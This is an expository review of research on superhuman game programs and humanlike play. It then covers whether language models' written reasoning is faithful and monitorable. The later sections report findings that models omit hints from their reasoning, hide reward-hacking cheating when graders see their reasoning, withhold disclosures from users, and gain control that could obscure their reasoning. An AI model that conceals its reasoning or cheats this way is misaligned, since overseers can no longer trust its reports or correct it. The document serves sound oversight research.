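A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, gives a better idea of how much learning from human games might weaken a program. AlphaGo Master used the same basic method but also learned from human data, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. In a separate tournament, it finished 327 points ahead of Master on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. So human data didn't limit Master to human level, but it may have kept Master from getting even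 better. The two programs also differed in other ways, such as the hand-designed features that only Master used.

AlphaGo Zero's play was more humanlike than these scores might suggest. The larger network was both stronger than the smaller one and closer to human play, predicting 51.3% of the professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, though it later preferred previously unknown variations. Although it would have played professional games differently, it predicted their winners better than the human-trained network did, with an average squared error of 0.177 instead of 0.207.

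Matching half of a professional's moves is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because many moves in Go are nearly forced and a few unusual ones can decide a game. The figure also describes only the network without search, and Silver and colleagues don't report how often the full program's moves matched those of professionals. Without search, the larger network was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. The 2,130-point gap suggests that much of the program's advantage came from calculating further ahead than anyone can. People calculate ahead too, so this part of its skill is an extreme form of a human one.

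### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a person

If superhuman play were just human play with fewer mistakes, we should be able to get humanlike play by weakening a strong program. Chess websites already do something like this by limiting how many moves ahead a program can look, so that ordinary people have a chance of beating it.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether this makes a program more humanlike. They took games from the website Lichess between players at nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1999, and left out opening moves and moves made in a hurry. This gave them about 500,000 positions per level, which they used to measure how often a program chose the same move as the person had.

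Researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could look. These matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were generally the best at predicting players of almost any level. If weakening Stockfish made it humanlike, a version as strong as a club player should have been the best at predicting club players.

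Limiting how far a chess program searches can bring it down to a human player's strength, but the two will still make different mistakes, just as two students can both score 60% on an exam and get completely different questions wrong. A human player might lose her queen because she was concentrating on her own attack and forgot about a bishop in the far corner. A program that looks five moves ahead will not forget the bishop, but it may walk into a trap that takes seven moves to close. The human player would avoid that trap because she has seen the pattern before.

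Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of people's moves, more than Stockfish did. This is a little surprising, because human experts had written Stockfish's rules for judging a position, whereas Leela had never learned from a human game. But one version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it wasn't imitating any particular level of player.

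The researchers then built Maia, using a network much like Leela's but training a version for each skill level on 12 million human games. Maia picks its moves without searching. It matched up to 52.9% of human moves, and each version was best at predicting players near the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, which is designed to win and therefore to avoid them.

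No program could get close to 100% on this test, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Later programs have still improved on Maia. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million fast games, using a design borrowed from language models. Allie matched 55.7% of moves on a test where Maia matched 51.6%. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), reached 57.1% on the same test. Allie also learned roughly how long people think about each move and when they resign. It resigned in 86% of the positions where a person had resigned and in only 0.1% of the others.

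### Humanlike mistakes without human ignorance

A program that makes a beginner's mistakes doesn't necessarily evaluate a position as a beginner does. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that imitates players of any level when given their rating. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blundered when imitating a weak player but found the best move when imitating a strong one.

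They first looked for evidence of chess knowledge in the network's internal activity. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier to detect from that activity whether the concept applied to the position. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating that Maia-2 was imitating. The network still represented the threat to its queen even when it was about to play like someone who had missed the threat.

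They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move and contains about 8% of its parameters. When the network was imitating the weakest players, the share of positions in which it found the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of this improvement could come from new skill in the retrained layer, but most of it remained when the researchers trained the layer only on activity from Maia-2's imitation of the strongest players. The network's internal activity must therefore have already contained the information needed for good moves.

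This shows that humanlike behaviour is poor evidence about inner workings. Someone who watched only Maia-2's moves would badly underestimate how much it could do after a small change. Maia-2 and beginners may still go wrong in the same way, since a real beginner might also notice a threat and fail to act on it.

### Getting stronger and more human at once

The best evidence against a simple trade-off comes from Jacob and colleagues, whose anchored programs search for good moves but pay a penalty for departing from a model of human play. Jacob and colleagues used Maia as the human model for chess and trained another on professional games for Go. They tested five anchor strengths, and the program explored 50 possible continuations before choosing each move. These are the percentages of human moves that the programs predicted:

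| People whose moves the program predicted | Human model alone | Best anchor strength | Loosest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess players rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a well-chosen anchor, the programs predicted people better than the human model did and won more than 85% of their games against it. They predicted people worse with the loosest anchor than with no search. This probably explains why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia less humanlike, since they used the search settings of an ordinary engine, which aren't meant to keep play close to a human's.

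Search can make a program more humanlike because good players search too. A strong player who is drawn to a sacrifice will check whether it works before playing it. An imitator that doesn't search will sometimes play sacrifices that don't work, which makes it both weaker and less humanlike than the strong player. A little search fixes both problems. In the table, the gain from search grows with the players' ratings, as we would expect if better players search more.

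Allie fits the same pattern. Search improved its predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher. Against opponents rated around 2500 (the top 0.4% on Lichess), Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. It had learned everything it used in that search, including how to judge a position, from human games. Search didn't make Allie less humanlike as measured by the share of human moves it matched across all levels of player, which was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it.

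Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, extended this to even stronger players. He took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely in each position, added Stockfish's assessment of each one, and trained a small network to combine the two. For fast games by players rated above 3000, the share of moves that the system predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Adding Stockfish's assessments to an otherwise identical system reduced prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The assessments helped most when Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player had avoided it.

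Cheating might explain this result. Programs and accounts that had broken the site's rules made up most of the raw data at the highest ratings. Carlson removed all those that Lichess had identified, but anyone who secretly used Stockfish without being caught would make Stockfish look like a good guide to human play. His results for Go are reassuring because a Go program's assessments helped to predict professional games about as much in 2014 and 2015, before professionals could learn from superhuman programs, as in 2025. The assessments didn't help to predict amateur games.

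### Why the gains stop near expert level

The same explanation suggests that strength and similarity to people can't rise together forever, because once a program has corrected the mistakes that experts don't make, only the mistakes it shares with them are left. Suppose that in a set of 100 positions, an imitator misses six good moves that experts find, and both miss another four. A little search finds the first six, which makes the program stronger and more like the experts. More search finds the other four, which makes it stronger but less like the experts, who still miss those moves.

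The programs that Jacob and colleagues built were probably not far past this point, if they had reached it. Winning 85% of games against Maia corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of points weaker than those players, so that lead would bring a program roughly up to their level. The researchers didn't test this against people. Even Allie with search only equalled very strong human players in fast games, which is well below the level of the best chess programs.

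These experiments show that a developer can make an imitator much stronger before its play has to become strange, but not that a program can be far stronger than every person and still play like a human. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence that it can't. The improvement that is possible before then may be enough for tasks that only need expert performance, such as reading routine X-rays. It would be less useful to someone who wanted a proof that no mathematician could find.

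Monroe and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion, that "human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals". They used the design behind Maia-3 for a second network, which learned from Leela's games against itself. This network made Leela more than 100 points stronger, and versions of Leela with such networks won several tournaments in which Stockfish also played. But Maia-3 and the Leela network were separate and trained separately. Their work shows that the same engineering can help with both goals, but it doesn't show that one system can achieve both at once.

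### Games with partners

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a program that knows nothing about people can in principle train against itself until it finds a strategy that won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why this stops being true when players need to cooperate. Many ways of cooperating may work equally well, and people use only a few of them. For example, the roads are as safe if everyone drives on the left as if everyone drives on the right. A program that practised only with copies of itself could learn either rule, and it would drive perfectly with those copies but not with people who had learned the other rule. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of language, since programs that had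 to invent a way to talk to each other would almost certainly not invent English.

Their test was Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, and winning without such help is almost impossible. The study used a version in which players can't talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

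DORA, an earlier program that learned Diplomacy without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did well among copies of itself but poorly among other players. Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave.

They also found that moderate anchoring to human play made their program stronger in Diplomacy. With a fairly tight anchor, the program predicted people about as well as a pure imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against a group of imitators. With a much looser anchor, it scored about 5% more than a similar program with no anchor and predicted people better.

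Bakhtin and colleagues then kept an anchor throughout RL and called the result Diplodocus. They entered two versions in a tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot, a program that had learned the best replies to an imitation of human players. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the points would be about 14%.

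| Program | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a tighter anchor | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a looser anchor | 26% |
| BRBot | Play against an imitation of people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. Their average scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three picked one as their preferred partner.

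Although another program began with networks trained to imitate people, it drifted away from human play as it trained through self-play without an anchor. In a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

However, Diplodocus didn't have to play exactly like a person. When predicting the other players' moves, it assumed that they would stay fairly close to human habits, some more than others. Its own moves were only very loosely tied to those habits, except on the first turn. Most of all, it needed an accurate picture of how people behave.

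When a job depends on other people, a non-human strategy may perform worse if they can't understand or predict it. A hospital scheduling system could find a timetable that no manager would have thought of, but the timetable will fail if the nurses can't follow it. Understanding people would be less of an advantage, though, if programs mostly worked with other programs. DORA did well when every other player was a copy of itself, and human customs might no longer help much in a company that ran all its departments with AI.

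### Strong programs with strange weaknesses

Superhuman Go programs have also lost to odd strategies that would not fool a competent amateur. A likely reason is that these programs learn mostly from games between strong players, usually copies of themselves. A strategy that any decent opponent would punish rarely appears in these games, so the program gets little practice at punishing it. An amateur can often handle a strange position by applying basic principles, such as checking whether a group of stones is about to be captured.

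AlphaGo Zero's training gave an early hint that a non-human route to great skill can leave gaps where people wouldn't expect them. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long chains of forced moves that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training, after it had mastered ideas that people find far harder.

Judging a superhuman system by human standards is risky. If a person can beat the world champion at Go, you can safely assume she won't lose a large group of stones to a trick her students would see through. You would have to check whether a program has this weakness, and testing it against stronger and stronger opponents might never reveal it.

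## Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

A Go program gives no reasons for its moves, so people can usually discover its blind spots only by beating it. A language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a reader might catch a mistake or a bad motive before it does harm. This works only if the text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer and people can follow it.

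A text can be readable or faithful without being both. If a manager hires her nephew because he is family and then writes a clear memo citing his experience, the memo is readable but unfaithful. A chemist's private shorthand may record exactly how she reached a result even though nobody else can follow it. Developers need to distinguish the two because training that makes reasoning more readable can also make it less faithful.

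### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer and compare them with what it wrote. The hint test gets around this by planting a reason:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers C.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that favours another answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is A.
3. If the model now answers A, the hint probably changed its mind. Models also change their answers at random, so researchers check that they switch to the hinted answer more often than to the others.
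4. The researchers then see whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

If a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times and mentions the hint in 25 of those cases, it scores 25%.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern.

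Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from the same year, changed the reasoning instead of the question. If you add a mistake to a model's reasoning and its answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the text. Models' answers depended heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, as you would expect if competence conflicts with legibility. But these models predate those that learn to reason at length through RL.

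Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the hint test to two of those newer models in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both disclosed hints more often than models without this training. The rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts, where an overseer would most want disclosure, and were also lower on harder questions.

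These poor results are hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model that doesn't mention a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. A neural network does many things at once, and any description in words has to leave most of them out. Similarly, a juror who explains her verdict by citing the fingerprints and the motive could be telling the truth, even if she doesn't mention that the foreman's confidence also swayed her. The paper also warns that developers who aim for a high score might teach models to mention hints without making the models' reasoning reflect what drives their decisions.

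This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring to an overseer, because a juror who cites the fingerprints and leaves out a bribe has also given an incomplete account.

A better defence of written reasoning is that the hint test mostly covers cases where a model has no need to write, such as following a professor's tip. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor models, a more practical question than whether it contains everything relevant. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found signs that the text might contain enough. It prefers to think of a chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than as the model's account of itself. Someone using a scratchpad to plan a bank robbery will write down what she can't keep in her head,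 such as the guards' timetable, even if she never writes that she wants to rob the bank.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) likewise found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a task requires it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues accept this but prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that it isn't enough for monitoring. If a model needs its reasoning, the reasoning must contain some information about the output, but not necessarily the information an overseer wants. Similarly, a baker's notes might include which icing she plans to use but not whether the cake contains nuts.

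A low score on the hint test is good evidence that a model's reasoning can't be trusted to reveal small influences, such as a bias towards what the user seems to believe. It is much weaker evidence that a model could carry out a long, complicated plan without writing any of it down. The test also works only if models use the hints. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used them much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which left little to measure.

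### Rewarding only results

Developers often reward a model for correct answers and ignore the reasoning it wrote before answering. There is a good argument that this keeps the reasoning honest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts. The model never loses reward for anything it writes there, so training gives it no incentive to hide anything and favours whatever reasoning helps it reach a good answer.

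But a reward for correct answers doesn't require the model to use its reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models do so anyway. They used two measures. The first, causal importance, works by cutting the reasoning off early and forcing the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ words or word pieces of its reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ of them. Then

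$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If a model is already 90% sure of its answer after one sentence and 92% sure at the end, it scores close to zero, because the rest of the text made almost no difference.

Their second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could use the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give what remains to another model, once with the original question and once without it. If the reasoning is complete, the second model should reach the same answer both times.

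Yu and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for correct answers on 40 kinds of problem, from geometry to rotating grids of numbers. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 kinds, and the sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other kinds, the model got better at the task while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the question.

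To test whether this reasoning helped the model answer, the researchers trained the same model to answer without any. On problems where both measures had ended up low, the model that answered directly did about five points better on average, so the written reasoning seems to have been unnecessary there. On problems where at least one measure had ended up high, the model that answered directly did 18 points worse.

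Two months earlier, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, had reported something that sounds like the opposite. They also rewarded correct answers, along with correct formatting, and found that reasoning often became easier to monitor without anyone asking for it. Another AI system, the monitor, read each chain of thought and judged, for example, whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was

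$$\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of other answers cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 70% of the others scores 0.56. One that flags everything scores zero.

Most of the improvement came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. Depending on the training data, the best score in that period was 0.06 to 0.17 higher than at the start, though picking the best score probably overstates the gain a little. After that, progress slowed or reversed. Training on science problems alone made one model slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder to monitor on code. The best results came from varied data that included instruction-following tasks, where the model has to meet explicit requirements about its answer.

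The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Xiong and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models before training | Had already learned to write long reasoning | Could follow instructions but hadn't learned to reason at length |
| Training problems | Mathematics, code, science and instruction-following | 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, many solvable without written reasoning |
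| A high score means | A monitor can tell what influenced the answer | The answer depends on the reasoning, or another model can recover the answer from it |
| Result | Early gains that depended on the data | Declines on nearly half of the problems |

The models' starting habits probably matter most. Yu and colleagues took eight problems on which both causal importance and sufficiency had ended near zero, and first showed the model explanations written by a stronger one. With 64 examples, causal importance rose during RL to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. Sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of falling below 0.1, and the model became more accurate. RL seems to strengthen whatever way of working a model already has. The models that Xiong and colleagues used reasoned in writing from the start.

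The studies also measured different things. Xiong and colleagues looked inside their models and found that easier monitoring went with more predictable responses and more attention to the question. It did not go with more attention from the answer to the reasoning, and often went with less. A model could therefore get better at mentioning a hint without depending any more on what it wrote, which would raise its score in one study but not in the other. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They checked for this by swapping the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the original scores for the larger of their two models, but agreement was inconsistent outside mathematics for the smaller one.

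Neither study provides evidence that a more capable model will automatically write more revealing reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that better performance sometimes went with worse monitorability. Training on hard problems gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. The likely cause is that the model rarely solved the hard problems, so RL had little to reinforce. This makes the result less worrying for anyone who wants to train models on problems that no person can solve.

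Yu and colleagues also found that adding either of their measures to the reward generally improved both, while the model stayed about as accurate as before. So a model can ignore its own reasoning without gaining anything by it, at least on puzzles like these.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well, even if the grader never sees the reasoning, because the habit can carry over. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and performance compared with ordinary training.

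### Can models control what they write?

To disguise its reasoning, a model would have to be able to control it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models were bad at following simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. No leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Some models noted in their reasoning that they were not complying, but still did not comply. When researchers trained one open model on mathematics with RL, its compliance rate fell more than tenfold.

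By November, the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL can also increase models' control over their reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

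The March result came from one model trained on one subject, so it isn't strong evidence that RL reduces control in general. The effect may well depend on what the training rewards. Learning to follow complicated instructions gives a model practice at controlling what it writes, which it wouldn't get from solving equations alone.

### Drift from ordinary language

RL can also make reasoning harder to read without making it less faithful. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2025 by rewarding a model that had only been pretrained for giving correct answers in the right format, with no human examples of how to reason. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages, often within a single answer.

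Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence when the other language has a handier word, and the model's reward did not discourage it. A bilingual reader or a translation program could still follow much of the mixed-language reasoning.

For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on a small set of readable examples and then added a reward for consistency:

$$\text{consistency reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

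The text became more readable, but the model became slightly worse at its tasks. This is direct evidence that greater legibility can reduce performance, though the loss was small enough that DeepSeek accepted it.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. The reasoning was in English, but words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" kept appearing where no English speaker would use them. A reader can sometimes guess the purpose of such a word from the context, but sometimes it may have none. A formula that rewards writing in English would still give these passages the maximum score, because all of these words are in the dictionary.

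Shopping lists change in a similar way. Anna's list might once have read "two pints of milk, brown bread, cat food". After ten years it reads "M, usual, thing for Tom". She isn't hiding anything, and the list still works for her, but a stranger couldn't shop from it. Lists drift towards such shorthand because all that matters is whether the right things get bought.

This kind of drift worries people who want to keep AI reasoning in human language. So far it has been modest, and most of what models write is still easy to follow. It is hard to say how far it would go with much more RL.

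### Rewarding reasoning that people can check

An obvious way to make a model's reasoning easier to follow is to reward readability. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers, and found that people with limited time then made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking its solutions.

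In one training game, a small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its other role for wrong solutions that did so. The wrong solutions gave the verifier practice at spotting convincing errors. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check, although no people took part in the training.

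The helpful prover became more accurate, but it improved less than a model trained only for correct answers. If a developer has to give up some ability to get solutions that a tired person can check, that is a trade-off between competence and legibility, and it appeared even in problems that children can solve. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Yu and colleagues found none when they rewarded sufficiency. But sufficiency is a weaker requirement, because a text can lead another model to the right answer without containing every step.

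The game also rewards solutions for being checkable, not for showing how the model found them. That is fine in mathematics, where a proof doesn't need to show how the mathematician discovered the theorem. It would be much less satisfactory if the reader wanted to know why the model recommended one supplier over another.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) looks back at a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model's reasoning was visible to the process that rewarded it. The model sometimes cheated, earning rewards without properly doing the task. In a passage quoted by Cheng, Google reports that the model failed to mention its cheating in 11.2% of cases at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

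Over the same period, features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. Suppose that the cheating itself also rose by 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All cheating | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who counted only the cases the model mentioned would conclude that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when in fact it had risen by a quarter.

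In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This suggests that showing the grader the reasoning caused the change, although the comparison involves only two small runs. The run with visible reasoning did not test rewards for readability itself, but it shows what can happen when any reward depends on what a model writes in its reasoning. If the grader marks down a solution because the reasoning admits to a shortcut, the model can score higher by not taking the shortcut or by not admitting to it, and the second is often easier to learn.

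Korbak and colleagues had warned of this in 2025. For the same reason, OpenAI remains committed to not training directly on the reasoning of its leading models. Avoiding such training protects faithfulness, but it leaves developers with fewer ways to correct reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

It may be possible to shape a model's reasoning without giving it an incentive to hide anything. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning is informative about what it does next. They don't use a monitor's scores or label any behaviour as good or bad, so the model loses no reward by admitting bad behaviour in its reasoning.

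They have the model try each prompt $n$ times, writing some reasoning and then an output each time. Let $q_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to the output of attempt $i$ when it follows the reasoning from attempt $k$, and let $L_i$ be the length of that output. The reward for attempt $i$ compares how likely its output is given its own reasoning with how likely that output is on average across the reasoning from all the attempts:

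$$\text{reward}_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{q_{ii}}{(q_{i1}+q_{i2}+\cdots+q_{in})/n}$$

Dividing by the length stops long outputs from earning more just because they are long.

Suppose a model plans a dinner four times and one attempt ends in "mushroom risotto". If the reasoning in that attempt makes risotto 80% likely, and the reasoning in the others makes it 10%, 10% and 20% likely, the average across all four is 30%. The reward, before it is divided by length, is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If all four attempts had contained the same vague reasoning about choosing something tasty and seasonal, risotto would have been equally likely after each, and the reward would have been zero.

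A model could cheat at this too, by inventing a code in which "seasonal" means risotto and "tasty" means lasagne. To discourage the model from changing what words mean, the researchers add a penalty when the same reasoning leads to different outputs than it did before training. They also focus the training on the least informative reasoning, since an overseer gains little from making clear reasoning clearer.

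Developers like short reasoning because it is cheaper, but a model that learns to be brief may leave out steps a monitor needs. In one experiment, another model judged an open OpenAI model's reasoning on hard science questions, using a four-point scale that combined completeness and clarity. The score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after training for brevity. A new method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, and it didn't reduce the model's performance on two other tests. The method also helped with two models whose earlier training had led them to conceal bad behaviour.

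The researchers then tried it on models whose reasoning nobody had damaged. A monitor read part of a model's reasoning about a possibly harmful request and predicted whether the response would be safe. These are the monitor's average accuracies on safe and unsafe responses, where guessing would give 50%:

| Set of requests | Before | After a reward for longer reasoning | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
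| HarmBench | 63.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 64.7% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 61.4% | 69.8% |

The gains didn't come from writing more, since the reasoning became shorter on all three sets. They also didn't come from copying the answer into the reasoning, because removing such copies hardly changed the results.

It is less clear that the reasoning became more faithful. On the safety requests, the model's final behaviour didn't depend any more on its reasoning than before. The model did become more consistent, less often writing a plan to help with a harmful request and then not carrying it out. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the share of answers with at least one sentence or passage that clearly affected the outcome rose from 15% to 18%, which is well within the margin of error.

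A monitor can also become more accurate because the model's behaviour has changed. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model behaves the same way but its reasoning now discloses it, from replacement, where the model switches to behaviour that its reasoning describes better. After training, the model gave fewer unsafe responses on two of the three sets of requests. That is welcome, but it makes it harder to tell how much more openly the model's reasoning would describe the bad behaviour that remains.

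The method also rewards information rather than clarity. The penalty discourages new codes, but it does nothing about a word such as "overshadow" that already had an odd meaning before training began. If the model can reliably infer what follows from its shorthand, the shorthand gets a full score. Anwar and colleagues treat readability as a separate problem, along with monitors that misread clear text.

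Still, this is the most promising of these methods, because it weakens the link between being candid and losing reward. The experiments used fairly small or open models, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains would survive further training or a model that was trying to avoid detection. They are particularly concerned about models that can solve hard problems without writing anything down, since such models have much less reason to write anything useful in their scratchpads.

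## Do more capable models still need to reason in writing?

Until recently, overseers could count on models needing to reason in writing to solve hard tasks. That is still true of the hardest tasks, but models can now work out much more before they write anything.

### Why long thinking has to pass through text

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that handle text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, a transformer runs through its fixed stack of layers once. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps per token that each depend on the one before. A longer question increases how much the model processes in parallel, but not the number of layers.

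After writing a token, the model goes through all its layers again with that token as part of its input. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens of reasoning before the answer, the longest possible chain has about

$$L \times (n+1)$$

steps. The model with 100 layers gets 100 steps if it answers at once, and about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens first. Any chain of more than 100 steps has to go through the text at least once, where an overseer can read it. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, calls this lucky, since models might have reasoned in long lists of numbers instead of English.

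The limit applies to the length of the chain, not to the amount of work. In the parcel game, each of 64 players has one fixed person they pass to, and following 40 passes one by one takes 40 steps. But a layer can do many things at once, so a model could work out where two passes lead from every player, use that to work out where four lead, and so on, finishing in about six rounds. Two models with the same number of layers can therefore differ a lot in how much they need to write, depending on which shortcuts they have learned. If a long problem has no shortcut, even a very capable model has to write out its reasoning.

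### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. Some planted hints. Others used problems that only a few methods can solve, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor had to identify the model's method. In the rest, the monitor had to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. Monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers.

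OpenAI then trained a series of models with RL on the same problems. The largest had used about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen internally. In general, a small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

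The small model's long reasoning uses more computing, though. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computing per token and answers after 200 tokens, while the small one uses 2 units per token and takes 2,000 tokens. The small model then uses 4,000 units and the large one 2,000. A developer who used the extra 2,000 units to let the large model think longer would get slightly better answers, but its reasoning would be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the sacrifice involved in choosing the easier-to-monitor option a "monitorability tax", and thinks developers may have to accept it when the stakes are high.

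These results are encouraging but fairly limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well. It also measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects it had used in training. The bigger problem for superhuman competence is that a developer can swap a large model for a smaller, more readable one only if the smaller model can do the task. The swap wouldn't work for a proof that only the largest model can find.

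An option that takes less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read the reasoning it writes before it replies. This helped most when the model had reasoned little the first time. Reading only the reply helped less, which suggests that the models withheld from the user some of what they disclosed in their reasoning.

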